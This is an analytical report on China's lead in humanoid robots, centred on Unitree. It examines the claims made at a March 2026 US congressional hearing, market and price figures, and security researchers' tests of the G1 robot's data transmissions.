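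The third part said South Korea had no physical AI models of its own to control how robots move. Physical AI is the usual Korean term for embodied AI. The country also had far too little training data and no open operating system that any Korean robot maker could adopt, so each company had to build its own. The article made a partial exception for Hyundai, which can draw on Boston Dynamics, its work on self-driving cars and its own robotics laboratory.

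Funding rounds show where investors expect progress, but they don't measure how well the software works. The gala doesn't prove that China leads in this software either, because its robots followed a planned routine, while the series is about software that lets a robot decide for itself what to do. Korean companies may be behind, but nobody had yet won the race to develop such software.

Hyundai has responded by working with foreign technology companies. In The Korea Herald, *Humanoid dominance* (Byun, 2026) contrasted China's closely connected robot industry with Hyundai's alliances with Google DeepMind and Nvidia. These alliances could fill some of the gaps in software, but Hyundai would then rely on American suppliers.

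### Public money and imported parts

On 6 October, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon brought robots from Unitree and AgiBot to a parliamentary audit to raise concerns about South Korea's competitiveness in physical AI. Global Times, again drawing on The Chosun Daily, reported that the robots walked in, shook hands with a representative and danced. The complaint in Seoul was that South Korea invested less in humanoids than China did, whereas the Washington hearing with Unitree in its title had been about national security.

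The government had already proposed 3.1 trillion won ($2.34 billion) for physical AI in its 2027 budget plan, more than three times the 2026 figure, Chen reported. Financial News' *The government will directly buy 200 units* (2026) described a plan for the state to be an early buyer of Korean-made robots, which would give their makers some revenue and a record of real use. An alliance of Korean companies and institutions aims to mass-produce humanoids by 2029, according to DW's *Humanoids* (2026).

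Buying Korean robots would help Korean manufacturers compete, but it would do less to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers if those robots contain imported parts. Domestic suppliers provide about 40 per cent of the components and materials in Korean robots, according to a Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade report quoted by The Korea Times. The newspaper compared this with a Chinese figure of 57.5 per cent, but that figure is for China's industrial robot market as a whole. The Chinese rates for key components such as gears, motors and controllers, which have passed 50 per cent, are a closer comparison.

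Financial News' *Localization Rate of Korean Robot Parts Stuck in the 40% Range* (2026) warned about a heavy reliance on imports in general and described Japan as the country with the strong parts industry, so the 40 per cent figure does not mean that the rest of the parts come from China. China's advantage is price. One Korean supplier told The Asia Business Daily in February that a drive component costing about 100,000 won from a Korean maker cost around 3,000 won from a Chinese one. The supplier was anonymous and the parts may not be of equal quality, but even a much smaller price difference would push a robot maker towards the Chinese part.

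In *US scrutiny of foreign robots, parts likely to benefit Korean makers*, Nam (2026) named LG Innotek and Samsung Electro-Mechanics as suppliers likely to benefit from US restrictions. Jin (2026), in *美, 中로봇 수입금지*, expected little benefit for Korean robot companies in the short term.

The strongest evidence for the dependence concern was China's announcement on 30 November of export controls on some legged robots, effective 29 December. Park (2026) reported in *中, 로봇 핵심 부품·기술도 수출통제…29일부터 시행* that the controls also cover software and integrated joints, which combine a motor, gears and a controller in one unit. Whether a robot is covered depends on technical criteria such as weight, speed, range and operating temperature.

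Chinese companies will need a licence to export these products. China's commerce ministry said the products have clear military as well as civilian uses, and that it would approve applications that met the requirements. The controls give Beijing a legal way to delay or refuse parts that a Korean humanoid maker needs, without banning exports outright. How much damage a refusal would do depends on how many Korean humanoids use Chinese joints, which cannot be determined from an average for all robot components.

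## What witnesses told the US Congress in March 2026

On 17 March 2026, a month after the gala, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing whose title named Unitree and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Lawmakers wanted to know whether federal procurement and supply-chain rules could handle the risks of Chinese AI, robots and sensors, according to HSToday's *Hearing Targets Risks to U.S. Infrastructure from Chinese AI and Robotics Systems*.

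Four people testified. Max Fenkell handles government relations for Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells data for training AI. Matthew Malchano is vice-president of software at Boston Dynamics, a competitor of Unitree. Michael Robbins heads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade association whose members include Boston Dynamics. Rush Doshi studies China at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and worked on the US National Security Council from 2021 to 2024.

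Three of the four witnesses spoke for businesses that could gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors or from federal support for American ones. Nobody from Unitree testified, nor did the security researchers whose findings the witnesses cited, or anyone from the universities and police departments that had bought Chinese robots.

Companies with a stake in the outcome can still be reliable witnesses to what they have seen for themselves. Boston Dynamics knows which customers it has lost, and a data company hears what its rivals charge. Their testimony is also good evidence of what an industry wants from government. It is much weaker evidence of the size of a market or the intentions of a foreign state, because on those subjects the witnesses relied on public reports or on figures that outsiders cannot check.

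### The gala as a measure of speed

Fenkell said in his spoken remarks that the video of the kung fu routine went viral because people compared it with the previous year's, when "the same robots could barely shuffle through a dance routine", according to The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns*, a South China Morning Post report. He said the robots were now "doing karate" and that this showed "the speed of this competition".

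At least one user on X had made the same comparison, but nobody has measured why people shared the clip. The two shows also used different robots, with the 2026 act relying heavily on a smaller model. Comparing them shows only how much Unitree improved at choreographed performances. To judge the speed of a competition, Congress would also have needed to know what American companies achieved in the same year.

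Fenkell's written testimony does not mention the gala. Malchano wrote in his that 49 Unitree humanoids were on stage, but he had probably confused the broadcast with Unitree's later video from the Temple of Heaven. Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer, Fiorillo (2026), repeated the number in June in testimony to another House subcommittee. Malchano drew a more modest conclusion than Fenkell, writing that putting fast-moving robots beside children on live television showed a high degree of confidence. That is fair, though such confidence does not show how often the robots fail.

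### Who owns the training data

In his written testimony, Fenkell (2026) argued that the United States leads in chips and AI models while China leads in data and in putting AI to use. Chatbots can learn from existing text, but a robot's model needs thousands of hours of recordings of physical tasks, which someone has to make. Fenkell described Chinese warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day solely to produce these recordings. He estimated that the Chinese government invests $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in AI data, compared with roughly $100 million in the United States.

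He wrote that China owns roughly 90 per cent of the "commercially available robotics AI data industry", according to Scale's internal estimates, and produces the data for 60 per cent less than American companies can.

Fenkell did not explain how the 90 per cent was calculated, and it is unclear whether it is a share of revenue, hours recorded or something else. The figure covers only "commercially available" data, so it leaves out data that robot makers collect for themselves and never sell. Fiorillo argued in June that data from robots at work is the most useful kind, and much of that probably never reaches the market.

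Roughly comparable public figures suggest a smaller share. ResearchInChina's market study, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence (EAI) Robot Data Industry Layout Research Report, 2026* (2026), values the world market at $242 million in 2025 and gives China 40 per cent of it. But it also values the Chinese market at 500 million yuan, or about $70 million, which is only 29 per cent. Both figures for China appear to cover spending within the country, much of it on equipment such as motion-capture suits, and to exclude data that Chinese companies sell abroad. ResearchInChina also credits Chinese companies with more than half of the world market for simulated data, so their share of sales could well be higher than 40 per cent.

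Scale's own output allows another rough check on the 90 per cent figure. Scale AI reported in *Scale's Next Era* that it delivered more than 150,000 hours of data to robotics and other physical AI customers in 2025. If the 90 per cent referred to hours, and Scale were the only seller outside China, Chinese companies would have needed to sell at least 1.35 million hours. Lightwheel, which ResearchInChina ranks first among them, had delivered just over 300,000 hours of its main video product. Other Chinese sellers could have made up the difference, but Fenkell gave no evidence that they had.

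He also called China's advantage "structural" and said that more investment alone would not close the gap. Later reports have weakened that claim. In November, TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* reported that Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that has ordinary people film themselves cooking and cleaning, had increased its annualised revenue from $1 million to $250 million within a year. That is more than ResearchInChina's estimate for the whole world in 2025. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (Cho, 2026) reported that one American robot-data company was requesting analysis of at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) described factory workers in India wearing cameras for the same purpose. These reports don't disprove an estimate made in March, but they show that buyers can find other suppliers quickly.

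China is also short of good training data. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 23,000 humanoids it shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical work on a production line, largely because of that shortage, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*.

On security, Fenkell argued that training data shapes how a robot behaves and where it is vulnerable. Someone who controls the data could poison it by slipping in examples that teach a model to misbehave. This is possible in principle, but he cited no case involving Chinese robot data. His footnote on backdoors concerns a DJI robot vacuum, a case unrelated to training data. According to Doshi's testimony, weak security in the system behind the vacuums let an engineer reach the cameras of 7,000 of them.

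Scale would benefit if Washington treated Chinese data as a threat, because American robot companies would then have to buy more data from sellers like Scale. The Information reported that Scale had hired hundreds of contractors around the world to operate robotic arms and film themselves doing tasks, and was selling the resulting data to robotics start-ups. On 16 March, the day before the hearing, Scale AI (2026) announced a partnership with the robot maker Universal Robots.

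### Thirty years in thirty months

Malchano wrote that Chinese and American robots "can now be built and programmed in 30 months" to do what Boston Dynamics took 30 years to develop. He credited advances in AI, which let robots learn movements through trial and error or by observing people.

He did not name a robot that had gone from nothing to Boston Dynamics' level in that time, or a task on which to compare them. Unitree is a poor example, since it had years of experience with quadrupeds before it made humanoids. Boston Dynamics also spent part of the 30 years finding out which designs worked, while later companies could start from what it had learned.

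By June the company had reworded the sentence. Fiorillo wrote that robots could be developed in 30 months "to perform feats that previously took 30 years to develop". This claim is easier to defend because it covers feats such as backflips but not factory shifts. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, quotes the founder of the Chinese robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

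The claim is plausible as a loose description of how much easier it has become to build an agile robot. But Malchano applied it to "their robots and ours", so it is not evidence that China is faster. If it is true, an American company that falls behind could also catch up quickly.

Malchano's account of the research market is stronger evidence, because Boston Dynamics experienced the change directly. He said its Spot quadruped dominated sales to universities from 2020 to 2022, and then cheaper Chinese robots, particularly Unitree's, took over within 12 to 18 months. He gave no sales figures, but he had little reason to invent a loss for his own company. He also listed five American police and public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese quadrupeds, and expected factories and security companies to follow.

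Malchano and Robbins both blamed unfair pricing. Malchano wrote that Chinese prices "can only be possible by government support", and noted that Unitree has a "little giant" designation, which makes a company eligible for tax breaks and grants. Eligibility doesn't establish how much support Unitree received, and neither man showed that it sells below cost. MERICS offers a more benign explanation for at least part of the price gap, which is that Chinese robot makers can buy batteries, sensors and motors from the supply chain for electric cars.

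Robbins also wrote of more than $137 billion in Chinese state investment funds. Doshi mentioned a fund of the same size and added that the money covers 20 years. It is also meant for AI and other advanced technologies. Spread evenly, it comes to about $7 billion a year for all these technologies combined.

### Laws, sensors and hidden access

Fong, the Republican who presided, asked what could happen if an attacker took control of a robot in a laboratory or factory. Malchano compared it to letting a hostile person into the building, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026). The robot could take photographs or destroy an assembly line.

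Robbins warned that a robot can expose data about its surroundings, that an outsider can disrupt or take control of it, and that software update channels can give its maker lasting access. He worried most about lidar, which the gala robots also carried, because it produces a detailed three-dimensional map of wherever the robot goes. He noted that Chinese intelligence had used lidar to try to map a US military site in the Philippines, although that case involved spies with a sensor, not a commercial robot sending back its map. Robbins also described Chinese lidar units at New York's JFK airport and Penn Station, but did not report that any data had leaked from them.

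Doshi emphasised Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work, and he argued that a company could neither refuse an order nor disclose it. Robbins went further and wrote that Chinese companies "can be, and are" compelled to act as instruments of the Communist Party. Neither cited an order to a robot maker, but that is little reassurance because secrecy would hide any such order. The law is a good reason not to rely on a company's promises, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely anyone is to misuse its robot.

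Malchano added that it can be "practically impossible" to rule out tampering by the manufacturer. If so, inspectors could find flaws in a Unitree robot but could never confirm that it was free of tampering. The argument supports choosing suppliers by country for the most sensitive sites, but it is much less useful for deciding what a university laboratory should buy.

The witnesses relied on a small set of published findings as evidence of actual flaws in Unitree's products. Robbins and Doshi both cited an Axios article about hidden remote access to the Go1, an older quadruped. Malchano and Doshi both cited an Interesting Engineering article about humanoids sending data to China every five minutes. Repeating the same research does not independently confirm it. Malchano acknowledged that the existing work consisted of "one-off studies" and said he knew of no comprehensive government study.

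The same three also cited reports of armed quadrupeds in Chinese military exercises. Doshi argued that every Unitree robot in an American warehouse brings in revenue and data that help develop military systems, but he gave no figures for the revenue or the data.

### What they asked for

Malchano's two written requests were mild. He wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect networks and infrastructure, to evaluate robots from adversary countries. He also asked Congress to pass H.R. 7334, a bipartisan bill to create a national robotics commission. Robbins also supported the bill, and he wanted a ban on federal purchases of ground robots from countries such as China, restrictions on Chinese lidar in critical infrastructure, and help for American manufacturers.

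Fenkell asked for a security study of American reliance on Chinese robot data. Many of his other requests had little to do with robots: a single national framework for AI regulation, at least five flagship AI programmes in federal departments by the end of 2028, and support for exports of American AI.

Doshi made the most far-reaching requests. He proposed extending the rules on Chinese connected vehicles to robots, and keeping Chinese robots out of ports, energy and water facilities, and government buildings. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to list and audit the Chinese robots they already had, and would get legal protection if they reported problems in good faith. He noted that the Federal Communications Commission could also act. He wanted the United States to build a common robot market with allies such as Japan, and to consider export controls on the AI chips inside advanced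 robots.

Those chips give the United States leverage. Most major Chinese robot makers work with Nvidia's products in some way, and Unitree was among the first to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer, according to MERICS. The two countries therefore depend on each other in robotics, which the warnings about Chinese dominance tended to obscure.

During questions, Fong asked whether Congress should limit federal purchases of Chinese technology, as it had with Huawei and the drone maker DJI. Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that summarises hearings, reports that Robbins and Malchano agreed. IANS's *US warns of China AI, robot threat* reports that all four witnesses did, but it misnames two of them and the presiding members. Doshi had requested such limits in writing, so at least three of the four witnesses supported them.

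### Disagreement and a forecast

No member appears to have challenged what the witnesses claimed about Unitree. The Democrats argued about who was to blame for American weakness. In a statement published by the House Homeland Security Committee's Democrats, James Walkinshaw called military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, a serious threat. He then criticised the Trump administration for its tariffs on allies, its treatment of immigrants and its decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, also attacked the chip sales, as well as cuts to research.

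The witnesses Malchano and Doshi wanted CISA to take on new work, but Walkinshaw said it had lost nearly a third of its workforce. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, blamed Democrats for a government shutdown that had put two-thirds of the agency's staff on leave.

Outside the hearing, MERICS was more sceptical. It called videos of dancing and kickboxing humanoids misleading because the robots rarely act autonomously in real time. It also noted that training data is hard to share between different robots, which makes much of the data market less valuable than it sounds. But it warned that European companies could lose to China in robots as they had in electric cars.

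The warnings evidently did not persuade some American companies. Fiorillo complained in June that Nvidia had picked Unitree for its humanoid research platform and that a data centre in Michigan planned to use 142 Chinese humanoids.

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that he saw a mix of "admiration and fear" about China's industrial policy. He did not expect major policy changes soon. He said the administration was stretched and the November midterm elections would push aside less urgent issues, even though robots were an area with more bipartisan support than most.

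He was right about the robotics commission for at least a few months. At the end of June, Boston Dynamics was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 7334, which by then had a companion bill in the Senate. The executive branch moved faster than he expected. The Defense Department added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, less than three months after the hearing, and a ban followed later in the year.

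## What market figures show about Chinese dominance

Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoid robots, and no published estimate contradicts this. But dominance could also be measured by low prices, control of the parts supply, patents, software quality or the number of robots doing useful work. China leads by a wide margin on some of these measures but has little apparent lead on others.

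### Robots shipped

No official worldwide count of humanoids exists, so the figures come from banks, research firms and the manufacturers. The Swiss bank UBS put 2025 shipments at about 18,600, including roughly 5,000 each from Unitree and AgiBot, according to The Korea Times. The research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000, about six times the 2024 total, according to the investing app Longport. Omdia, another research firm, counted only about 13,000, ranking AgiBot first and crediting Unitree with about 4,200. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports Unitree's own figure, from its prospectus, as more than 5,500.

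The counts differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. Some companies sell robots with a human torso and arms on a wheeled base. Unitree excludes wheeled models when it lists its humanoid series, but an analyst who includes them will get a higher total and perhaps a different ranking.

Production also differs from sales. The entrepreneur Josef Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, found in Unitree's filings that it made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, about 26,000 of them quadrupeds. The other 6,000 or so were presumably nearly all humanoids, a little more than it shipped. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the gap of more than 5,000 robots between Omdia and UBS. Some of the gap probably comes from guesswork about what private companies sold.

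According to UBS's figures, Unitree and AgiBot together shipped about 10,000 of 18,600 robots, or 54 per cent. In July 2026, CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products over national security* gave an estimate of roughly 85 per cent for all Chinese makers. The two figures are compatible, since 85 per cent of 18,600 is about 15,800, which would leave about 5,800 robots for the other Chinese makers.

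The two companies' share also depends on the estimate of total output. MERICS reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world's output, which implies a world total of roughly 14,200. Using that total would raise the two companies' share to 70 per cent, based on the same 10,000 robots.

China's share has grown since. Worldwide shipments reached about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, more than any of these estimates for all of 2025, and over 97 per cent came from China, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Definitions are still inconsistent, and The Standard's figure of 23,000 Chinese humanoids for the same six months exceeds Xinhua's worldwide total. For the third quarter, the research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates 16,500 shipments, up 347 per cent on a year earlier, according to Modern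 Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026).

Chinese sales figures in general may also be unreliable. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese firms can collect subsidies by exaggerating how many robots they buy, and that start-ups may inflate their sales to advertise large commercial orders. They consider sales abroad a better test. Shipment totals probably also miss some Western robots, because a company that tests its humanoids in its own factories has not shipped them.

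None of this would overturn a share of 97 per cent, but the market is small. IDC values it at $440 million for 2025. Chinese makers of industrial robots, the arms and other machines already used in factories, took in about $33.4 billion in 2024, some 75 times as much. China is strong in that market but much less dominant. Domestic suppliers provide more than half of the industrial robots that China installs, but only 31 per cent in its car industry, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. Japanese and European companies supply most of the rest.

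### Who buys them

Unitree told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 came from research and education, and 9 per cent from industry. Josef Chen found that at least half of the industrial share came from humanoids that give guided tours at companies, which leaves under 5 per cent for factories and other industrial work. His host at Unitree named Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and universities as customers.

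Laboratories buy Unitree's machines because they are cheap and available. Xuesu Xiao, a roboticist at George Mason University, told the newsletter Understanding AI that ten years ago, only people who could build a four-legged robot could study how one walks. His laboratory now has four of Unitree's, which cost about $15,000 each.

This is a real but limited form of influence. A researcher who has written software for the G1 has a good reason to buy the next model. But a laboratory that loses its supplier loses a research tool and some months of work, which is a much smaller problem than a port being unable to unload ships.

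Far fewer robots are at work than have been sold. In *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (June 2026), Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki estimated that more than 250 Unitree robots were working in "labor settings". They had also heard that the company was about to ship its 10,000th humanoid, so the share at work was perhaps 2.5 per cent. That fits an estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of the humanoids China shipped in early 2026 could do practical work on a production line.

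Heat was one of the obstacles. The original G1 could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before its motors had to cool. With its arms bent, it lasted two or three minutes and then needed about half an hour of rest. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think Unitree has since improved the motors enough for some real jobs, although they had no endurance tests to confirm this. Тітаренко reports in *Unitree G1+* that the motors of the G1+, which Unitree released in September, heat up 72 per cent less.

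### What investors paid for

Unitree's revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) in 2025, and humanoids overtook quadrupeds as its largest source of income. It went public in August at 150.80 yuan a share, according to a notice in 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the offer price, and then fell back. Understanding AI later put the company's value at $34 billion, roughly 136 times its 2025 revenue.

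That price makes sense only if humanoids find a far larger market than laboratories and stage shows. It reflects investors' hopes, while Unitree's recent results are more ordinary. Revenue grew 49 per cent in the first half of 2026, after more than quadrupling in 2025. In the first quarter, profit excluding one-off items fell 53 per cent from a year earlier as expenses grew. Unitree warned in its prospectus that cooling demand for rented robots could push the industry into a price war.

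### Whether the low price needs a subsidy

Competitors complain about Unitree's prices more than any other part of its lead. The base G1 costs about 85,000 yuan ($12,300) in China, and the G1+ sells for $14,000. In June Unitree cut the starting price of a simpler humanoid, the R1, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). MERICS compares the G1 with Tesla's Optimus, at around €25,800, and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, at €120,000 or more. The comparison somewhat overstates Unitree's price advantage, since the G1 is the height of a child and Atlas is a full-size industrial machine.

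Malchano, the Boston Dynamics executive, told Congress in March that such prices were possible only with government support. Knuhtsen and colleagues' cost estimate for the G1 can be used to test that claim. They examined the robot's design, spoke to manufacturers of every component and checked items with buyers and sellers in the supply chain. They estimated that the parts cost $8,976 in total, according to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis深度研报：宇树将主导全球机器人产业*. At a pre-tax price of $27,300, that gives a gross margin of 67 per cent.

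That margin seems to leave out assembly. Materials made up 81.7 per cent of Unitree's production costs in 2025, and labour and overheads accounted for the rest. If the same proportions hold for the G1, each one costs about $11,000 to make and the margin drops to 60 per cent. Unitree reported a gross margin of 60.13 per cent for its main business in 2025. The match is partly luck, because the company's figure averages many models and prices, but it suggests the estimate of the parts' cost is about right.

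The $27,300 robot is Unitree's G1 EDU Advanced, a research version with 29 powered joints. The cheaper base model is a harder test of whether Unitree's prices cover its manufacturing costs. It probably costs less to make than the research version, but even if it cost the same, Unitree would roughly break even at the Chinese price. 서울신문's *1800만원 로봇, 부품값 882만원… 핵심은 ‘데이터’* (2026) put the cost of the G1's parts at 8.82 million won (about $6,000) and its price at around 18 million won, about twice as much.

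Unitree therefore does not need a subsidy on each robot to sell at these prices, and Malchano's claim was too strong. Cheap labour explains part of the gap. Josef Chen saw people winding copper wire around motor cores on old-fashioned machines, and calculated that the robots would cost about 50% more to make at American wages. Cheap parts also contribute to the gap. A standard robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*.

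State support may still lower the price indirectly. Some of those parts are cheap because China spent years building up its battery and electric-car industries, and a study of one robot's components cannot separate that help from ordinary economies of scale. Robot makers also received more than $20 billion in government grants, loans, tax credits and venture capital in late 2024 and early 2025, according to a Reuters figure cited by Grant-Chapman and colleagues. The state supports demand as well. In 2025 the state-affiliated phone company China Mobile, an investor in Unitree, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and others.

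State investors also bought shares in the stock-market listing. Portfolios of the national pension reserve and the investment arms of three state companies, in oil, electricity and telecommunications, bought about 9 per cent of the shares on offer for some 549 million yuan ($81 million), according to a second notice in 中国证券报 (2026). The AI developer DeepSeek, which was named with Unitree in the title of the March hearing, bought another 2.3 per cent. All of them paid the same price as other investors in the offering, so the purchases were investments rather than gifts, but the state's shares give it a financial interest in Unitree's success.

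Low prices have not yet made humanoids worth buying for most factories. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, calculates that a humanoid is worth buying at about 160,000 yuan if it replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and has to pay for itself in two years. The average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The G1 costs well under 160,000 yuan, but the calculation assumes that the robot does as much work as the person it replaces. A robot that is half as productive would have to cost 80,000 yuan, slightly less than a G1.

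### Parts and patents

China is home to 63 per cent of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts, according to MERICS. Many of them developed as suppliers to electric-car makers, and some car companies now make robots themselves. GAC's GoMate humanoid uses batteries derived from its cars, and XPeng's Iron robot navigates with sensors and algorithms developed for self-driving. Unitree designs more of its own parts than most companies, including motors, gearboxes, controllers and lidar. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that powered joints account for 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a company that makes the joints cheaply controls most of that cost.

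China is weaker in precision parts. One German and two Japanese companies (Schaeffler, THK and NSK) supply 90 per cent of the ball screws that robots use for exact positioning. A Chinese ranking of key components cited by MERICS gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The shortage of domestic screws probably affects Unitree less than some of its rivals, because the G1's joints use a strong motor and a simple planetary gearbox. The C is worrying for the United States, because an American company that stops buying from China may have to look to Japan or Europe.

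Published figures overstate China's lead in humanoid patents. Chinese applicants held 60.8 per cent of humanoid patents at the world's five largest patent offices by mid-2026, up from 51.8 per cent in 2024, according to *China tightens humanoid patent grip with 60% share* (Byun, 2026). The United States had 21.8 per cent and South Korea 4.6 per cent. In the first half of 2026, China filed 1,584 applications and the United States 113, but these numbers will change because offices normally publish applications only after 18 months.

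China's own patent office is one of the five, and a patent granted only there does not prevent anyone from building the same robot in the United States. A patent count also gives a trivial improvement to a finger joint the same weight as a better way to walk. Byun cites a more useful measure, a South Korean assessment of how well each country's robots handle objects on their own. With the United States set at 100, China rose quickly from 79 in 2022 to 90 in 2024 but remained behind.

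### Software and Western progress

China depends most on foreign technology in software. Unitree, for example, trains complex movements in Isaac Lab, a simulation tool made by Nvidia. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis described the G1 as entirely free of American components. That may be true of the basic robot, for which Nvidia's onboard computer is an optional extra, but it doesn't account for the software used to train it.

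The United States has not made these onboard computers a focus of its export controls, partly because they are poorly suited to training large AI models. MERICS expects this could change as the computers become more powerful. A ban would hurt Chinese companies trying to build robots that make their own decisions. It would have less effect on robots that follow a routine planned in advance, like those at the gala.

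American research also leads in vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and turn them directly into movements. According to MERICS, Google DeepMind originated the approach and remains a leader with its Gemini Robotics models, while Nvidia, Stanford University and the American robot maker Figure have developed their own models. MERICS judges that Chinese teams are progressing on particular tasks but still lack general models. China's 66.3 per cent share of patents on AI models for robots suggests a Chinese lead, but it has the same weaknesses as the other patent counts. Fenkell estimates that China owns 90 per cent of commercial robot data, but nobody outside his company can check that figure.

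Unitree openly acknowledges that its humanoids still have far to go. In a 2025 slide that staff showed Josef Chen, the company put the breakthrough for humanoids two to three years away, defining it as a robot succeeding 80 per cent of the time on 80 per cent of unfamiliar tasks. Chen's host also told him that Wang Xingxing had asked a G1 to fetch a bottle of water from another room, which it did, slowly. The robot was running GPT-6, an American model from OpenAI.

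Western companies have to catch up in manufacturing. Tesla, Figure and 1X were still increasing production in late 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Boston Dynamics has promised to make humanoids on a large scale for its owner, Hyundai. Pearl (2026) reported in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* that the company appointed Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI, as chief executive in October. Pearl was sceptical that Boston Dynamics' robots would soon be doing industrial work.

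### Which kinds of dominance the figures support

China dominates the manufacture of cheap humanoids and quadrupeds. Its exact share is uncertain, but no plausible correction to the counts would put another country ahead. The parts study suggests that Unitree can keep its prices low without a subsidy on every robot. Chinese companies also have a clear lead in most ordinary parts. The case for dominance in high-precision parts or software is weak, and the robots do too little useful work so far for any country to dominate that area.

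For now, the concern about dependence therefore applies mainly to laboratories. It could spread quickly if the software improves, even if the improvement comes from outside China. An American model that made humanoids good at factory work would create demand for hundreds of thousands of robot bodies, and only Chinese companies currently come close to making that many.

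## What security tests found in Unitree robots

The five-minute figure that witnesses cited at the March hearing comes from two papers on Unitree's G1 that security researchers published in September 2025. People who call the robot a spy usually combine four claims. Tests have confirmed two of them, that the G1 sends data and that outsiders could take over several Unitree models. The evidence is mixed on the third, that Unitree doesn't tell owners the robot sends data. The fourth is that a government uses this access, and no published test has found one doing so.

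### One experiment in two papers

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how Mayoral-Vilches took apart a G1 owned by his company, Alias Robotics, which specialises in robot security. He copied the robot's files, studied the program that starts and supervises its other software, and watched its network connections while it ran. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) summarises this work and also describes a Bluetooth flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found separately.

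The researchers confirmed on several G1s that the robots share an encryption key. But their evidence about what data the robots send out is a single ten-minute recording from 9 September 2025. Both papers use that recording, so they count as one experiment.

The test was well designed because the researchers read the messages inside the robot, just before encryption, so they know what the messages contained. Someone watching the network from outside would have learned only how much data passed and where it went.

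The robot's settings called for a report every 300 seconds, and the recording showed the same interval. At that rate, a G1 sends 12 reports an hour, or about 24 on a two-hour battery charge. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, so the reports from a full charge total around 110 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

The reports were only part of the traffic. In ten minutes the robot sent 187 kilobytes to one server and 27 kilobytes to another, and the papers don't itemise the rest of that data. Mayoral-Vilches also gives a speed of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection and treats it as a continuous flow. At that speed the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, some 400 times what he counted, so the figure can't be an average. It is probably the connection's speed while the robot was sending data.

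### What left the robot

The recorded messages contained data about the robot itself. The G1 also collects a lot of data about its surroundings, but the researchers did not see that data in the messages.

| Data | In the recorded messages? |
|---|---|
| Battery charge, voltage and temperature | Yes |
| Tilt and heading of the body | Yes |
| Position and temperature of the joints | Yes |
| List of running software and its status | Yes |
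| Processor, memory and storage use | Yes |
| Sound from the microphones | No |
| Camera video | No |
| Lidar scans and 3D maps of the surroundings | No |
| Satellite position and record of movements | No |

The longer paper's opening summary nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are more careful in the shorter paper, where they acknowledge that their inspection was too limited to confirm that sound, video or spatial data left the robot.

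Ten minutes of speech compressed to 8 kilobits per second, a rate that some internet phone calls use, would take up about 600 kilobytes. The robot sent 215 kilobytes to the two servers combined, which is too little for continuous speech at that rate and far too little for continuous video.

This doesn't rule out the robot sending sound by another route or at another time. The G1's voice-chat software connects to a third server, and the researchers did not report what that traffic contained. Because an online chatbot has to receive the user's words, some speech or text probably leaves the robot when somebody talks to it. The robot also has software installed for streaming video to the cloud, but this doesn't show that it has sent any video.

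The G1 also passes unencrypted sound and video between its own programs, so someone on the same local network could listen in without Unitree's help.

Months of the joint and movement data in the reports could reveal an organisation's routines and, indirectly, the layout of its rooms, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University. The review also notes that public evidence about the G1's data comes mainly from the two 2025 papers, and that nobody has replicated it at scale across different versions of the robot's software.

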